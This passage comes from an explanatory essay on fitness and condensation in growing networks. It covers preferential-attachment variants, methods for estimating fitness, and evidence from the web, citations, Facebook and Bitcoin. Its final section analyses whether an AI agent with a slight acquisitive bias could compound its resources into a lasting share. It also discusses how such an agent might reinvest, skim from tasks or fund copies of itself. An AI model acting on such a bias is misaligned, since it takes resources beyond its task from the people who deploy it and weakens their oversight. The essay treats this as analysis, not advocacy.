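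With γ above 1, nodes that arrive late have almost no chance of catching up. Suppose γ = 2 and the leader already has 1,000 links and receives nearly every new one. A new node of ordinary fitness then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever gaining a contested link, and a node ten times as fit has about a 1 in 100 chance. Fitness can determine which node wins only while the first few nodes are arriving.

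In *Condensation phase transition in nonlinear fitness networks*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2011) simulated growing networks with both fitness and a feedback exponent, γ. At γ = 2, the most connected node kept a large share of links whether fitnesses varied widely or hardly at all. That node was more likely to be the fittest when fitnesses varied widely. When fitnesses were nearly equal and γ was large, the earliest node could become the most connected whatever its fitness. The simulations ran for only 1,000 steps and were averaged over 100 runs, so they are weak evidence about the exact boundary between the two outcomes. Su and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell from a condensed network's structure whether fitness or strong feedback caused the condensation.

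### Fitness that adds to degree

Suppose a node's chance of the next link is proportional to k + b, where k is its number of incoming links and b is its own fixed bonus. If the average bonus is B and each newcomer sends out m links, a node that entered at step s follows on average

k + b = b (t/s)^(m/(m + B))

The exponent is the same for every node, so a node with a 5% larger bonus has 5% more incoming links than an ordinary node of the same age, and this advantage stays at 5% however many times the network doubles in size.

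A latecomer with too small an advantage over an older node stays behind on average, however long the network grows. If B = m and the network doubled before the latecomer arrived, its bonus must be at least 41% larger than the older node's for it to get ahead in the long run.

Lodewijks and Ortgiese (2020), in *A phase transition for preferential attachment models with additive fitness*, prove what happens when bonuses have no upper limit. For B = m, the outcome depends on how common very large bonuses are:

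- If they are rare enough, one of the oldest nodes has the most links regardless of its bonus. Exponential and log-normal distributions both belong here, although in the multiplicative model they send all contested links to ever fitter nodes.
- If the proportion of bonuses above x falls as a power of x with an exponent between 1 and 2, the leader combines a large bonus with early arrival. Its degree still grows more slowly than the network, so its share tends to zero.
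- If that exponent is below 1, the average bonus is infinite. The largest degree then grows in proportion to the network, but each fixed node eventually stops gaining links, so the lead keeps passing to newer nodes.

A finite share for one node therefore requires bonuses of wildly different sizes, which is the opposite of a small edge.

Many real advantages probably have both an added and a multiplied part. Iyer's rule, fk + b, includes both, and the multiplied part determines how fast a node grows in the long run. Links can even condense on the nodes with the smallest starting popularity b.

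### Fitness that changes over time

A node's fitness advantage compounds only while the node keeps it. In *Dynamical fitness models* (Cipriani and Fontanari, 2019), each node draws a random increment between 0 and 1 at every step. In one version, a node's fitness is the sum of its m most recent increments, so after m steps nothing remains of the old value. Cipriani and Fontanari prove that no condensation occurs in this version. On average, a node's chance of gaining a link is then proportional to its degree alone, up to a constant factor, much as in a network of equally fit nodes.

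In another version, each node's fitness is the sum of its first m increments and then stays fixed. The network should then behave like the original model. In simulations it condensed whenever the original model with the same final fitnesses did, but Cipriani and Fontanari have no proof. They also simulated nodes that keep adding increments for as long as the network grows. A condensate seemed to appear when the number of increments grew in proportion to the network's size, but this remains a conjecture.

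They do prove a related result for fixed fitness. If fitness is a sum of m increments whose average is below 1/2, and extremely high increments are rare enough, the original model condenses once m is large enough. The upper limit on fitness is then more than twice the average, which is the bound found earlier. But as m grows, fitnesses cluster more tightly around their average and almost none come near the limit, so a network of realistic size would show no sign of the condensation.

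When fitness changes, but not constantly, a node's lead depends on its average fitness edge over the network's doublings in size. With growth exponents near 1/2, a node that keeps a 5% edge for 20 doublings ends up with 41% more links than an equally old rival. If its fitness is instead redrawn at random every doubling, either 5% above or 5% below the rival's, the two typically end up with link counts only about 8% apart. The node keeps the links it has gained, but later bad draws offset the lead from earlier good ones.

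Attractiveness can also fade with age, as when readers stop citing an old paper. Suppose that every node's attractiveness fades in the same way, and that an ordinary node multiplies its first links by K before it stops growing. A node with relative fitness g then multiplies its first links by K^g. If K is 100, a node with a 5% fitness advantage multiplies them by about 126. Its advantage compounds only until the node stops growing, so it ends up with about 26% more links than an ordinary node that started with the same number. Because every node eventually stops gaining links, any single node's share of the links shrinks toward zero as the network keeps growing.

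### Links that move and nodes that disappear

*Condensation and topological phase transitions in a dynamical network model* (Ferretti, Mamino and Bianconi, 2013) lets link ends move, whereas in the original model they stay fixed. New links attach to nodes in proportion to degree alone. For each new link, the model also detaches w existing link ends and reattaches them by the same rule. Nodes differ only in how easily they lose links, a property that Ferretti and colleagues call negative fitness.

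If all nodes lose links equally easily, gains and losses from rewiring cancel out, and degrees follow the usual square-root law. Now suppose one node loses links 5% less readily than the others. Their growth equation gives this node an exponent of

1/2 + 0.025w

The edge compounds faster when more links move. At w = 1, it equals a 5% edge in gaining links. At w = 10, the node overtakes a rival with a head start of one doubling after two more doublings, instead of the 20 needed at w = 1. If w exceeds 20, the node's degree grows faster than the network while its share is small. Rewiring creates link ends for nodes to compete for without adding newcomers, so it works much like a lower entry ratio. In Sotolongo-Costa and Rodgers's model, links likewise condense more easily when there are fewer new nodes per link.

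When loss rates vary across the whole population, links condense only if w exceeds both 1 and a critical value, which is lower when nodes differ more. In simulations by Ferretti and colleagues, the largest node's share of links still shrank as the network grew, and the condensed links were spread over a small set of nodes around a central one. Ferretti and colleagues attribute this to their model's rule of at most one link between any two nodes and no self-links. A node already linked to many others often cannot accept another link.

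Removing nodes at random, by contrast, lets the gap between a fit node and a less fit one keep growing, because every surviving node loses the same proportion of its links on average. But a slightly fitter node may be removed before its advantage matters. If one node is removed for every ten that arrive, about 21% of nodes survive 20 doublings of the network's size, which is the time a node with a 5% fitness advantage needs to overcome a head start of one doubling.

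Iyer analyses an extreme case, a growing tree model proposed by Bianconi, in which each node can receive new nodes only once. The model picks an active node with probability proportional to its fitness, attaches a fixed number of new nodes to it and then makes it inactive. A fitter node tends to be picked sooner but gains no more links than any other, so its advantage does not compound.

### The rules compared

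| Growth rule | Effect of a small edge | Can a single node keep a finite share? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness times degree (original model) | Compounds slowly | Only if it is more than 1 + r times as fit as its rivals and no newcomer matches it |
| Best of R sampled nodes, mean R above 2 | Counts as much as a large edge if it changes the node's rank | Yes, but only for a time, until a fitter node takes over |
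| Best of R sampled nodes, mean R of 2 or less | Also depends only on rank | No |
| Feedback weaker than proportional | Settles at a fixed ratio | Not in a growing network |
| Feedback stronger than proportional | Slightly improves the odds in the early race | Yes, permanently, and it may be a less fit node |
| Fitness added to degree | Never compounds | Only for a time, and only if the average bonus is infinite |
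| Fitness redrawn constantly | Averages out | No |
| Fitness that settles early | Compounds as in the original model, according to simulations | Probably as in the original model |
| Attractiveness that fades to nothing | Compounds until it fades | No |
| Rewired links | Compounds faster when more links move | Not in the simulations |
| Random removal of nodes | Compounds while the node survives | Not permanently |
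| One win per node | Brings the node's turn forward | No |

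## Do real networks show fitness differences and condensation?

Researchers need a record of a real network's growth to find out which growth rule it follows and how much its nodes differ in fitness. A snapshot of degrees is not enough, because different rules can produce the same power law. With dated links, researchers can see how many links each node had when each later link arrived, and check whether some nodes gained more links than their degree explains.

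### Estimating fitness from a growth record

The simplest method relies on the growth law. If a node's degree grows as a power of network size, plotting the logarithm of its degree against the logarithm of network size gives a straight line whose slope is the node's growth exponent. In the original model this slope is f/L, where f is the node's fitness and L is a constant shared by all nodes, so the ratio of two nodes' slopes is the ratio of their fitnesses.

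Chance limits the precision of this method. When a node that starts with k links doubles them under the fitness rule, chance typically shifts the logarithm of its growth by about 1/√(2k), while a 5% fitness advantage shifts it by 0.035. The node must start with about 1,700 links for that advantage to be twice the typical effect of chance. For a 50% advantage, it needs only 17. Researchers can therefore detect large fitness differences from the records of individual nodes, but can detect small ones only for nodes with very many links.

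The slope method also assumes that feedback is proportional to degree. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2015), in *PAFit*, made the opposite simplification: they let the feedback take any form but treated all nodes as equally fit. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, then estimated both together. In their model, the chance that node i gains the next link is

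fᵢA(kᵢ) / (f₁A(k₁) + f₂A(k₂) + f₃A(k₃) + …)

where A can be any function of degree. For a trial set of fitnesses and a trial A, multiplying these chances over every link in the record gives the likelihood, and the method searches for the values that make it as large as possible. In the four-node example, the link to C had a 27% chance under the stated fitnesses and 17% if all nodes were equal. That one link favours the stated fitnesses by 1.6 to 1, and a real record multiplies thousands of such ratios.

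On its own, this search would assign high fitness to nodes that were merely lucky, and a fitness of zero to any node that gained no links. Pham and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls each fitness towards the average of 1. Suppose a node gained 6 links when a node of average fitness would have gained 2. The raw estimate is 3, but a penalty suited to a population whose fitnesses have a standard deviation of 0.32 reduces it to 1.25. If the node had gained 600 links against an expected 200, the same penalty would reduce the estimate only to 2.9. They choose the penalty's strength by fitting the model to the first three quarters of the links and checking which strength best predicts the last quarter.

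The assumption about feedback matters a great deal. In their software paper, *PAFit*, Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017) simulated a network of 1,000 nodes with a feedback exponent γ of 0.5 and then estimated γ in several ways.

| Assumption in the estimate | γ | Standard deviation of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the simulation | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| None (joint estimate) | 0.52 | 0.23 |
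| Feedback proportional to degree | 1 (imposed) | 0.56 |
| No feedback | 0 (imposed) | 0.50 |
| All nodes equally fit | 0.60 | 0 (imposed) |

The joint estimate recovers γ well but understates the differences in fitness. Wrongly assuming proportional feedback makes those differences look almost twice as large as they are.

### How much do nodes differ?

Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009), in *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, applied the slope method to 13 monthly crawls of 17,500 websites, from June 2006 to June 2007. About 10 million pages appeared in all 13 crawls, but only 6.5% of them gained incoming links more than twice. The growth exponents of those pages averaged 0.30 and followed an exponential distribution that stopped at about 2.

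The fitnesses behind these exponents may differ much less. Kong and colleagues estimate that at least 0.77 pages disappeared for every page created, and random deletion lowers every exponent by the same amount. In their model, the exponent is

f/A − D/(1 − D)

where D is the number of pages deleted per page created and A is now a constant that plays the part of L. With D = 0.77, the subtracted amount is 3.3. That makes f/A about 3.6 for the average growing page and 5.3 for the fastest, so the fastest pages are only about 1.5 times as fit as the average growing page.

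Even that figure is shaky, because the fit numbers the months from 1 to 13, as if the web had begun in June 2006. The exponents rank the pages, but their scale depends on this arbitrary starting date.

Pages of the same age give better evidence that fitness differs. Kong and colleagues studied pages that first appeared in July 2006 and found that, by the following June, the proportion with k incoming links fell as 1/k² over a thousandfold range. If these pages were equally fit and had each started with one link, the distribution would be roughly exponential, and only about one page in 500 million would have 20 times the average. Luck under the original rule cannot produce so many heavily linked pages, but some of them may have received many links at once when they were new, rather than being fitter.

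The joint method gave smaller fitness differences among network scientists. Pham and colleagues examined 1,498 scientists from 2000 to 2007, linking those who had written a paper together. Feedback was almost exactly proportional to degree (γ = 1.00 ± 0.05), and most fitnesses were close to 1. Barabási had the highest, 1.42, and the tenth highest was 1.21. These estimates rest on only 1,255 new links, fewer than one per scientist, so the penalty pulls them strongly towards 1. No scientist had more than 37 collaborators, and even for a node that starts with 37 links and doubles them, the estimated growth exponent has a typical error of about 17%.

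On Facebook, feedback was much weaker. Pham and colleagues used about 804,000 posts that users wrote on each other's walls between 2007 and 2009, counting each post as a link to the wall's owner. They found γ of about 0.43, with the attachment function levelling off for the most popular users. Most fitnesses were again near 1, but a few were very high, and fitness explained the number of new posts a user received far better than the number of posts they already had. At that γ, a user with 5% higher fitness than an otherwise equal rival would have a lead that levels off at about 9%.

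Citations need a model in which attention fades. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, multiplied fitness and past citations by a third factor that declines with a paper's age. For a paper of age t, the model gives

citations = 30(e^(λΦ) − 1)

where λ is proportional to fitness and Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. (The 30 stands for the number of references in a typical paper.) Two further parameters for each paper set how soon its citations peak and how quickly they decline. Once Φ reaches 1, the total depends on λ alone.

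Wang and colleagues fitted this formula to papers from the Physical Review journals. In one example, λ was 2.87, which implies about 500 lifetime citations. A paper 5% fitter would receive about 580, or 16% more. Larger differences in λ have a much larger effect. For the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a rise from 2.4 to 3.33 between 1996 and 2005 raised a paper's expected lifetime citations from 300 to 812.

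### Bitcoin and a circular definition

Aspembitova, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Fitness preferential attachment as a driving mechanism in bitcoin transaction network*, studied more than 25 million payments among over 5 million Bitcoin users between 2009 and early 2013. They concluded that fitter users get richer, rather than users who are already rich. New payments did not go preferentially to users with many past transactions or large holdings. Users' fitnesses followed a power law and stayed roughly constant over time.

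The trouble is that Aspembitova and colleagues defined fitness as a user's share of all new links in a given month. Under plain preferential attachment among equal users, that share is on average proportional to degree. Degrees follow a power law, so the shares would too, and the largest shares would change only slowly. The measured distribution of fitness would therefore look much the same whether or not users differed in quality. Their simulation then assigned links in proportion to power-law fitnesses, so it was almost bound to reproduce the power law of degrees, as it did.

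Their separate test for feedback is stronger evidence, but other studies disagree with it. In *Do the Rich Get Richer?*, Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2014) found that preferential attachment proportional to degree drives the growth of the same payment network. Di Francesco Maesa and colleagues, cited in *Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies*, studied payments up to December 2015 and found a rich-get-richer process in the accumulation of wealth. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies count payments. Most users have made very few transactions, so an analysis that doesn't correct for the number of such users will find that most payments go to them.

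### Why growth records are ambiguous

A fitness estimated from a node's growth only restates that growth and cannot explain it. For example, Kong and colleagues looked at pages that passed 1,000 incoming links during the year. They chose a threshold for starting degree such that as many pages succeeded from below it as failed from above it. Of the successful pages, 48% had started below this threshold and were counted as "talented winners". Their formula gave 48.8%, but it used growth exponents from the same year, so the close match is largely a result of reusing the same data.

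A result from Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. They chose papers with λ near 1 from three very different journals and found that the papers' citation counts converged within 20 years. But λ is fitted to citations and alone determines the final total in the formula, so papers with equal λ must converge wherever the formula fits well.

Luck can also look like fitness. Suppose 1,000 equally fit nodes enter a network at about the same time with one link each. Because the luck factor is exponentially distributed, the luckiest node ends up with about 7.5 times the group's average degree. If the network has since grown a thousandfold, someone who looked only at the final degrees would conclude that this node was 58% fitter than the others. The likelihood method mostly avoids this mistake because it compares each new link with the degree the node had when the link arrived.

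The choice of which nodes to include can also create patterns. Kong and colleagues found that pages with few links had the highest average fitness, and they suggest that new pages get a slight boost. But they included only pages that gained links at least three times. On their scale, a page that goes from 1 link to 4 has a growth exponent of about 0.54, while one that goes from 100 to 103 has an exponent of about 0.01. The filter therefore excludes slow-growing small pages but keeps slow-growing large ones, which could account for much of the pattern.

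When attention fades with age, a very fit node that grows slowly can have as many links at a given time as a less fit one that grows quickly. For example, a paper with λ = 1 that has almost finished collecting citations after five years has about 52, the same as a paper with λ = 2 that is halfway through (Φ = 0.5). The first will gain almost no more, while the second will reach about 190. Only the shape of the early citation curve can distinguish them, and for most papers that curve contains a few dozen citations.

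Fitness can also change over time, and the estimate is then some average over the period observed. Kong and colleagues could not reject constant fitness over their one year of data, but they expect the assumption to fail over longer periods, for example when an old page suddenly becomes topical.

An independent measure of quality, made before the growth, would avoid this circularity, but none of these studies has one. Kong and colleagues judged the content of some of their fittest pages interesting, but they already knew which pages had grown. Wang and colleagues explicitly define fitness as the community's response to a paper, not its intrinsic value.

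### Prediction on later data

The best answer to the objection that fitness estimates are circular is to estimate fitness from one period and test it on another. If early growth were pure luck, adding the estimate to a node's current degree would not improve predictions of its later growth.

Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the first five years of citations for Physical Review papers from the 1960s, then forecast a range for each paper's citations at year 30. The actual number fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. Three standard growth curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models, underestimated citations for more than half the papers by over two standard deviations. A version of their model with fitness and fading but no preferential attachment worked for rarely cited papers but failed for the others. This is fairly good evidence that past citations attract new ones.

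The figure of 93.5% shows that the model's uncertainty estimates are roughly correct. Its predictions of a paper's citations may still be imprecise, because a forecast range can be wide.

Reia and Fontanari (2021) ran a harder test in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*. They fitted the citation model to the first ten years of citations for 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, all with at least 10 citations in their first five years, and forecast each paper's total at year 50. They also sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation curves. For the class whose citations came earliest, the best forecast was that no more would arrive. The citation model did best in the other three classes, but its average error was about 40% in the class with the latest citations.

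That last class matters most for hubs. A paper in it had about a 60% chance of being among the 10% most cited, yet after two years its citation count was similar to that of other papers. Reia and Fontanari conclude that early citations are of little use for recognising such papers. Their test is somewhat biased against the model, because they sorted the papers using all 50 years of data, and any forecast will do poorly on papers selected because their citations came late. Still, if the papers that later become highly cited cannot be recognised after ten years, their fitness cannot be inferred from their early citations.

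Pham and colleagues also tested their joint model on later Facebook data. It predicted the last quarter of the posts better than models with fitness alone or feedback alone. But they used that same quarter to set the strength of the penalty, so the test was not fully independent.

Successful forecasts show that something about a node persists, but not what it is. A famous author or a prominent journal could give a paper the same steady advantage as higher quality would.

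### Has anyone observed condensation?

In 2001, Bianconi and Barabási suggested two possible cases of condensation. One was Microsoft, which had kept its dominance while the market for operating systems grew rapidly. The other was a web page with about 10 million incoming links, far more than any other page in a crawl of more than 200 million. They were cautious about the web and left open which phase real networks are in, pending future data.

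Neither case is strong evidence. The Microsoft example includes no fitness distribution and no series of market shares at different market sizes. Customers can also change supplier, whereas links in the model are permanent. Even lasting dominance would not show that fitness was the cause, because a lack of new competitors or stronger-than-proportional feedback can also produce it. If fitter rivals keep arriving, as in the original model, condensation would not let one company keep its share forever.

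If pages have about ten links each, the web page had roughly 0.5% of all links. A node can easily have a larger share in a network of equally fit nodes, which cannot condense at any positive r. The table shows the typical link share of the oldest node in such a network, if that node starts with all the link ends.

| Entry ratio r | 1,000 nodes | 1 million nodes | 1 billion nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
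| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 87% | 76% | 67% |

At r = 0.1, the rough estimate for the web, the oldest of 200 million pages would have about 18% of the links. A large share at one date is therefore weak evidence of condensation. A better test would track the share as the network grows, but at r = 0.1 it falls by only about 6% each time the network doubles. The leader's share also declines in a condensed phase, though even more slowly, so even a good series of measurements might not show which phase the network is in.

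Condensation depends on the very fittest nodes, which are too rare to measure well, so measuring the fitness distribution does not settle whether a real network condenses either. Kong and colleagues describe fitness on the web by an exponential curve with a sharp upper limit. The fitness density of new nodes is then positive at the limit, so the network never condenses. The penalty that Pham and colleagues use corresponds to a gamma distribution, which has no upper limit, so under proportional feedback all contested links would eventually move to ever fitter nodes. Both curves can describe ordinary nodes reasonably well, but they give opposite answers about condensation.

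The answer may not matter in practice. If the fitness distribution runs from zero to an upper limit and has the shape that Kong and colleagues measured, and nothing is deleted, L exceeds h by only about one part in 10^38. The network is then mathematically in the fit-get-richer phase, but no observation could distinguish it from a condensed one.

Some of the measured networks do not meet the conditions for lasting concentration. On Facebook, feedback is too weak for any user to keep a finite share as the network grows. In the citation model, every paper eventually stops gaining citations, so its share of a growing literature tends to zero. The network of scientists has the right kind of feedback, but its highest estimated fitness is 1.42 times the average, and lasting concentration in the original model requires more than twice the average. A value of 1.42 could be enough only if the entry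 ratio were below 0.42.

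## Would a slight acquisitive bias in an AI agent act as a fitness advantage?

No published work appears to apply a fitness model of network growth to AI agents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) comes closest, defining an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. That definition is closer to link share than to f, because it measures how far a system has spread, and f is meant to be one of the causes of that spread. The Bitcoin study had problems because it confused cause and result in this way.

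The comparison therefore has to start from definitions.

| In the fitness model | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Node | An agent that holds resources and acts over a long period |
| Link end | One unit of resources, such as a dollar or an hour of computing time |
| Degree | The agent's holdings |
| Relative fitness, g | The growth rate of the agent's holdings, divided by that of an ordinary agent with equal holdings |
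| Contested links | Resources that existing agents compete for |
| Entry ratio, r | Resources that new agents bring with them, divided by contested resources |

A link joins two nodes, while a dollar has one holder, but this difference is harmless because the urn version of the model already treats link ends as separate balls. Spending is more of a problem because nodes in the original model never lose links, whereas agents use up resources all the time. "Holdings" here therefore means what is left after spending.

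An agent's share can grow without reducing what others already have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power, as it defines the term, is not inherently rivalrous. Similarly, a high-fitness node in the fitness model gains new links that might have gone to other nodes, but it does not take their existing links.

### Why an agent might want more than its task needs

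Money, computing time and access are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek them whatever its goal is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes this idea by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and studying agents that act optimally in mathematical models of step-by-step decisions. In many of these models, certain symmetries make power-seeking actions optimal for most possible goals. The paper makes no claim about when such behaviour could become plausible on a large scale.

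*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but allows that real agents could have values that make them disinclined to seek it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models were strongly averse to coercive power.

None of this gives a value for g. The theory is about the direction of an agent's bias. To use that bias in a fitness model, we would need to know its size, and it would have to affect the growth rate.

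In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue, without assuming any acquisitive bias, that humans could lose influence simply because AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply and so come to command a growing share of economic resources. This competence advantage could be far larger than 5%, and a slight acquisitive bias would add to it.

### The argument in five premises

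The case that a slight bias leads to a large and lasting share can be set out as follows.

1. An agent gains resources in proportion to what it already holds.
2. The bias multiplies the rate of gain and does not merely add a fixed amount.
3. The bias lasts, and rivals do not copy it.
4. The edge exceeds the entry ratio.
5. Owners, taxes or shutdown do not take the gains back.

### Do gains grow in proportion to holdings?

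The return an agent can expect on invested money is roughly proportional to its capital, since twice the capital buys twice as many shares. Computing time may work similarly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that running another copy of an AI system requires only computing resources, so an agent with twice the computing time can run twice as many copies of itself.

But many agents don't get their resources by investing what they already hold. A coding assistant works on what people assign to it, and its budget depends on the task. The premise is false for such an agent, so no amount of bias will compound. Even an agent that does invest will take its best opportunities first, so its returns will diminish as its holdings grow. If its gains grow as holdings to the power 0.8, a 5% edge produces a lead that levels off at 28%.

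Even with diminishing returns, an agent's gains can stay proportional to its capital while it is small. A small investor in a big market earns the going rate on every dollar, even if returns for the economy as a whole fall as capital accumulates. This argument weakens once the agent holds a large part of the market, because its own investments then push down the return.

Feedback could also be stronger than proportional. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that invests in the power to take resources from weaker agents. It must first take enough from weak agents to build the power to take from strong ones. Under this kind of feedback, a head start can matter as much as an intrinsic advantage, so a slightly biased agent that starts behind may never gain much.

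### Does the bias multiply growth?

Suppose an agent likes to keep a reserve of 5% more computing time than its task needs. It stops acquiring more once it has the reserve, so its holdings stay at 1.05 times those of an ordinary agent. Now suppose instead that it skims ten extra hours from every task. This is a fixed bonus if its number of tasks stays constant, but if that number rises in proportion to its holdings, the bonus does too.

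The bias works like f only if the agent uses its surplus to gain more. The simplest case is an agent that spends less and reinvests more. A slight difference in behaviour can then make a large difference in g, especially when other agents spend nearly everything they earn. Suppose every agent earns 10% a year on its holdings, and ordinary agents spend nine tenths of that and reinvest the rest. Their holdings grow by 1% a year. An agent that spends 5% less than they do grows by 1.45%, so its relative fitness is 1.45. If ordinary agents spend only a fifth of what they earn, the same 5% cut gives a relative fitness of 1.01.

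Everything in this example grows slowly, so even with a relative fitness of 1.45, the thrifty agent takes about 155 years to double its holdings relative to an ordinary agent's.

Economists have studied this kind of competition for decades. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, considered households that differ in patience and cannot borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, restate his result that the economy has a single steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

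Capital accumulates until its return, after depreciation, falls to the lowest rate that any household will accept for delaying consumption. If one household accepts 4% and another requires 4.1%, the return settles at 4%. The second household then prefers to run down its capital and ends up with none. The outcome is the same however small the gap is, as in a closed population under the fitness rule.

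Mitra and Sorger prove that the economy reaches that state when time runs continuously, and that the most patient household owns everything after some finite time. When households decide in discrete periods, the economy can fail to reach it. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly ends up with no capital.

Becker's households face no risk and all expect the same future. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders survive when outcomes are uncertain and traders disagree about the odds. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the answer with a survival index:

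survival index = ln β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient traders, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs about the odds are from the truth (zero when they are correct). If traders can bet on every possible outcome and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes from the market.

In one of Blume and Easley's examples, β is also the fraction of wealth that a trader reinvests each round. If one trader reinvests 96% and another 95%, and both know the odds, the first doubles its wealth relative to the second about every 66 rounds. If they bet on a fair coin and the thriftier trader believes that heads comes up 60% of the time, its index falls below the other's and its relative wealth halves about every 70 rounds. The break-even belief is about 57%, so one extra percentage point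 of reinvestment offsets an error of about seven percentage points in the probability of heads.

#### When wanting more backfires

An agent can also pursue resources by taking bigger risks, but this usually fails. Blume and Easley show that investors who bet too heavily on the more likely outcome end up with a share of wealth that tends to zero, even when they earn more on average than investors who judge the odds correctly.

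Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and any stake on the correct side doubles. One agent puts 60% of its holdings on heads and 40% on tails in every round. Its holdings grow by 4% a round on average, and by about 2% a round over a typical long run. A greedier agent puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails. Its average gain is 16% a round, but only because of a few extremely lucky runs. Over a typical long run it loses about 25% a round, because each tails wipes out four fifths of its holdings.

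In a Pólya urn, chance affects each ball separately, so its effects mostly average out in large holdings, but they do not average out when an agent bets its whole fund. For such an agent, g has to be measured by typical growth, and a preference for large gains can push g below 1.

An acquisitive agent can also lose its advantage if people trust it with less work. If it keeps 5% more from each job but gets 5% fewer jobs, its relative fitness is 1.05 × 0.95, which is slightly below 1. This can happen even if users never detect the bias, as long as they notice that a rival does the same work for less. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a reason to expect the reverse in some cases: an agent with more influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so its creator may welcome the bias.

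Some market conditions favour saving even when it rests on a mistake. Blume and Easley find that when traders cannot bet on every outcome, those who are irrationally optimistic about an asset may save so much to buy it that they drive out traders with correct beliefs, who sensibly choose to consume more. In a growing economy, the survival index gains another term, which favours traders whose appetite for further consumption fades slowly as they get richer. An insatiable AI agent might do well on that term.

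So a slight acquisitive bias acts as a fitness advantage if the agent spends less than its rivals, invests what it saves and judges risks about as well as they do, but not if it merely hoards a reserve, gambles or overcharges.

### Does the bias last, and do rivals copy it?

An edge of 5% adds about 3.5% to an agent's relative holdings each time an ordinary agent's holdings double. If the developer replaces the agent after three doublings, its lead stops growing at 11%. The waiting times for a small edge are dozens or hundreds of doublings, and one version of an AI agent seems unlikely to stay in service that long.

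The bias might persist after the agent is replaced, though. *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong, suggests that machine-learning training can give rise to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, as competitive economies and ecosystems do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an AI's decisions as the product of cognitive patterns that gain and lose influence through selection. If training keeps rewarding an acquisitive pattern, each new version of the agent may have it too. But the pattern's lead carries over only if the old version's resources pass to the new one. Selection can also work against the pattern, since a developer who penalises it will tend to remove it.

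Rivals may also copy the habit. Blume and Easley argue that whether wealth moves to successful traders or other traders learn from them depends on which process is faster. Houses in Ithaca, New York, sell so slowly that people may learn faster than they trade. In large financial markets, trading is much faster than learning, so wealth can move before others catch up. Spending less is easy to imitate, and an edge of 5% would need many doublings to matter, so copying is a serious objection to this premise.

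If every agent adopts the same acquisitive bias, no agent has an edge over the others. Agents as a group could still gain an advantage over people who have not adopted it.

### Does the edge exceed the entry ratio?

Suppose all AI agents together add $20 billion to their holdings in a year, and $5 billion of this is start-up money for newly deployed agents. The other $15 billion is contested, so r is 1/3 and a single agent needs an edge of more than 33% to keep a finite share. If new agents bring only $0.5 billion of the $20 billion, r is about 0.026 and an edge of 5% is enough.

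Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for AI agents. It is probably high while companies are deploying many new agents with fresh budgets, and a slight bias then has very little effect. The ratio could fall a long way if deployment slowed and existing agents kept reinvesting.

A low starting budget is not enough to make r small. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy in which new households keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on conditions, either the most patient households own all the capital or less patient ones keep some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. For AI agents, any income that does not depend on holdings, such as a fixed fee for each assigned task, dilutes the leader's share in the same way as start-up money.

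Newcomers may also be fitter. If next year's agents are 20% better at gaining resources, an older agent with a 5% bias is less fit than they are. The bias can help it only against agents of similar ability, unless its successors inherit both the bias and the holdings.

An acquisitive agent could avoid part of the problem by funding newcomers itself. Start-up money that goes to copies of the agent dilutes the original but not the group of copies.

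### Do the gains stay where they are?

Most agents do not keep their profits. In what is probably the most common arrangement for an agent that handles money, the owner withdraws everything above a fixed working balance at the end of each month. The agent then starts every month with the same amount, so nothing compounds, and the argument fails more completely than it would under any tax.

The effect of a tax depends on where the money goes. Suppose total resources grow by 4% a year, no new agents arrive, and a tax takes 1% of every agent's holdings each year. If the government divides the proceeds equally among a large number of agents, a large agent gets almost nothing back. It has to gain 5% a year to keep up with the 4% growth, so it needs an edge of 25%. If the proceeds go back into the pool that agents compete for, an agent with any edge still wins, and does so faster than without the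 tax, because more resources change hands.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, analyse a similar contest. Agents meet in pairs, and the winner of each encounter takes an amount equal to a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. Richer agents have better odds of winning, and a wealth tax redistributes part of everyone's holdings. The richest agent's long-run share is

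1 − tax/advantage

when the advantage is larger than the tax, and zero otherwise. A tax two fifths as large as the advantage leaves the richest agent with 60%.

This is nearly the formula for a single strong node, whose final share is close to 1 − r/(g − 1) when its edge is small. The entry of new nodes reduces a strong node's share, much as redistribution reduces an oligarch's. But in the model of Boghosian and colleagues, the advantage comes from being rich, so anyone who became rich would have it, whereas a bias belongs to a particular agent.

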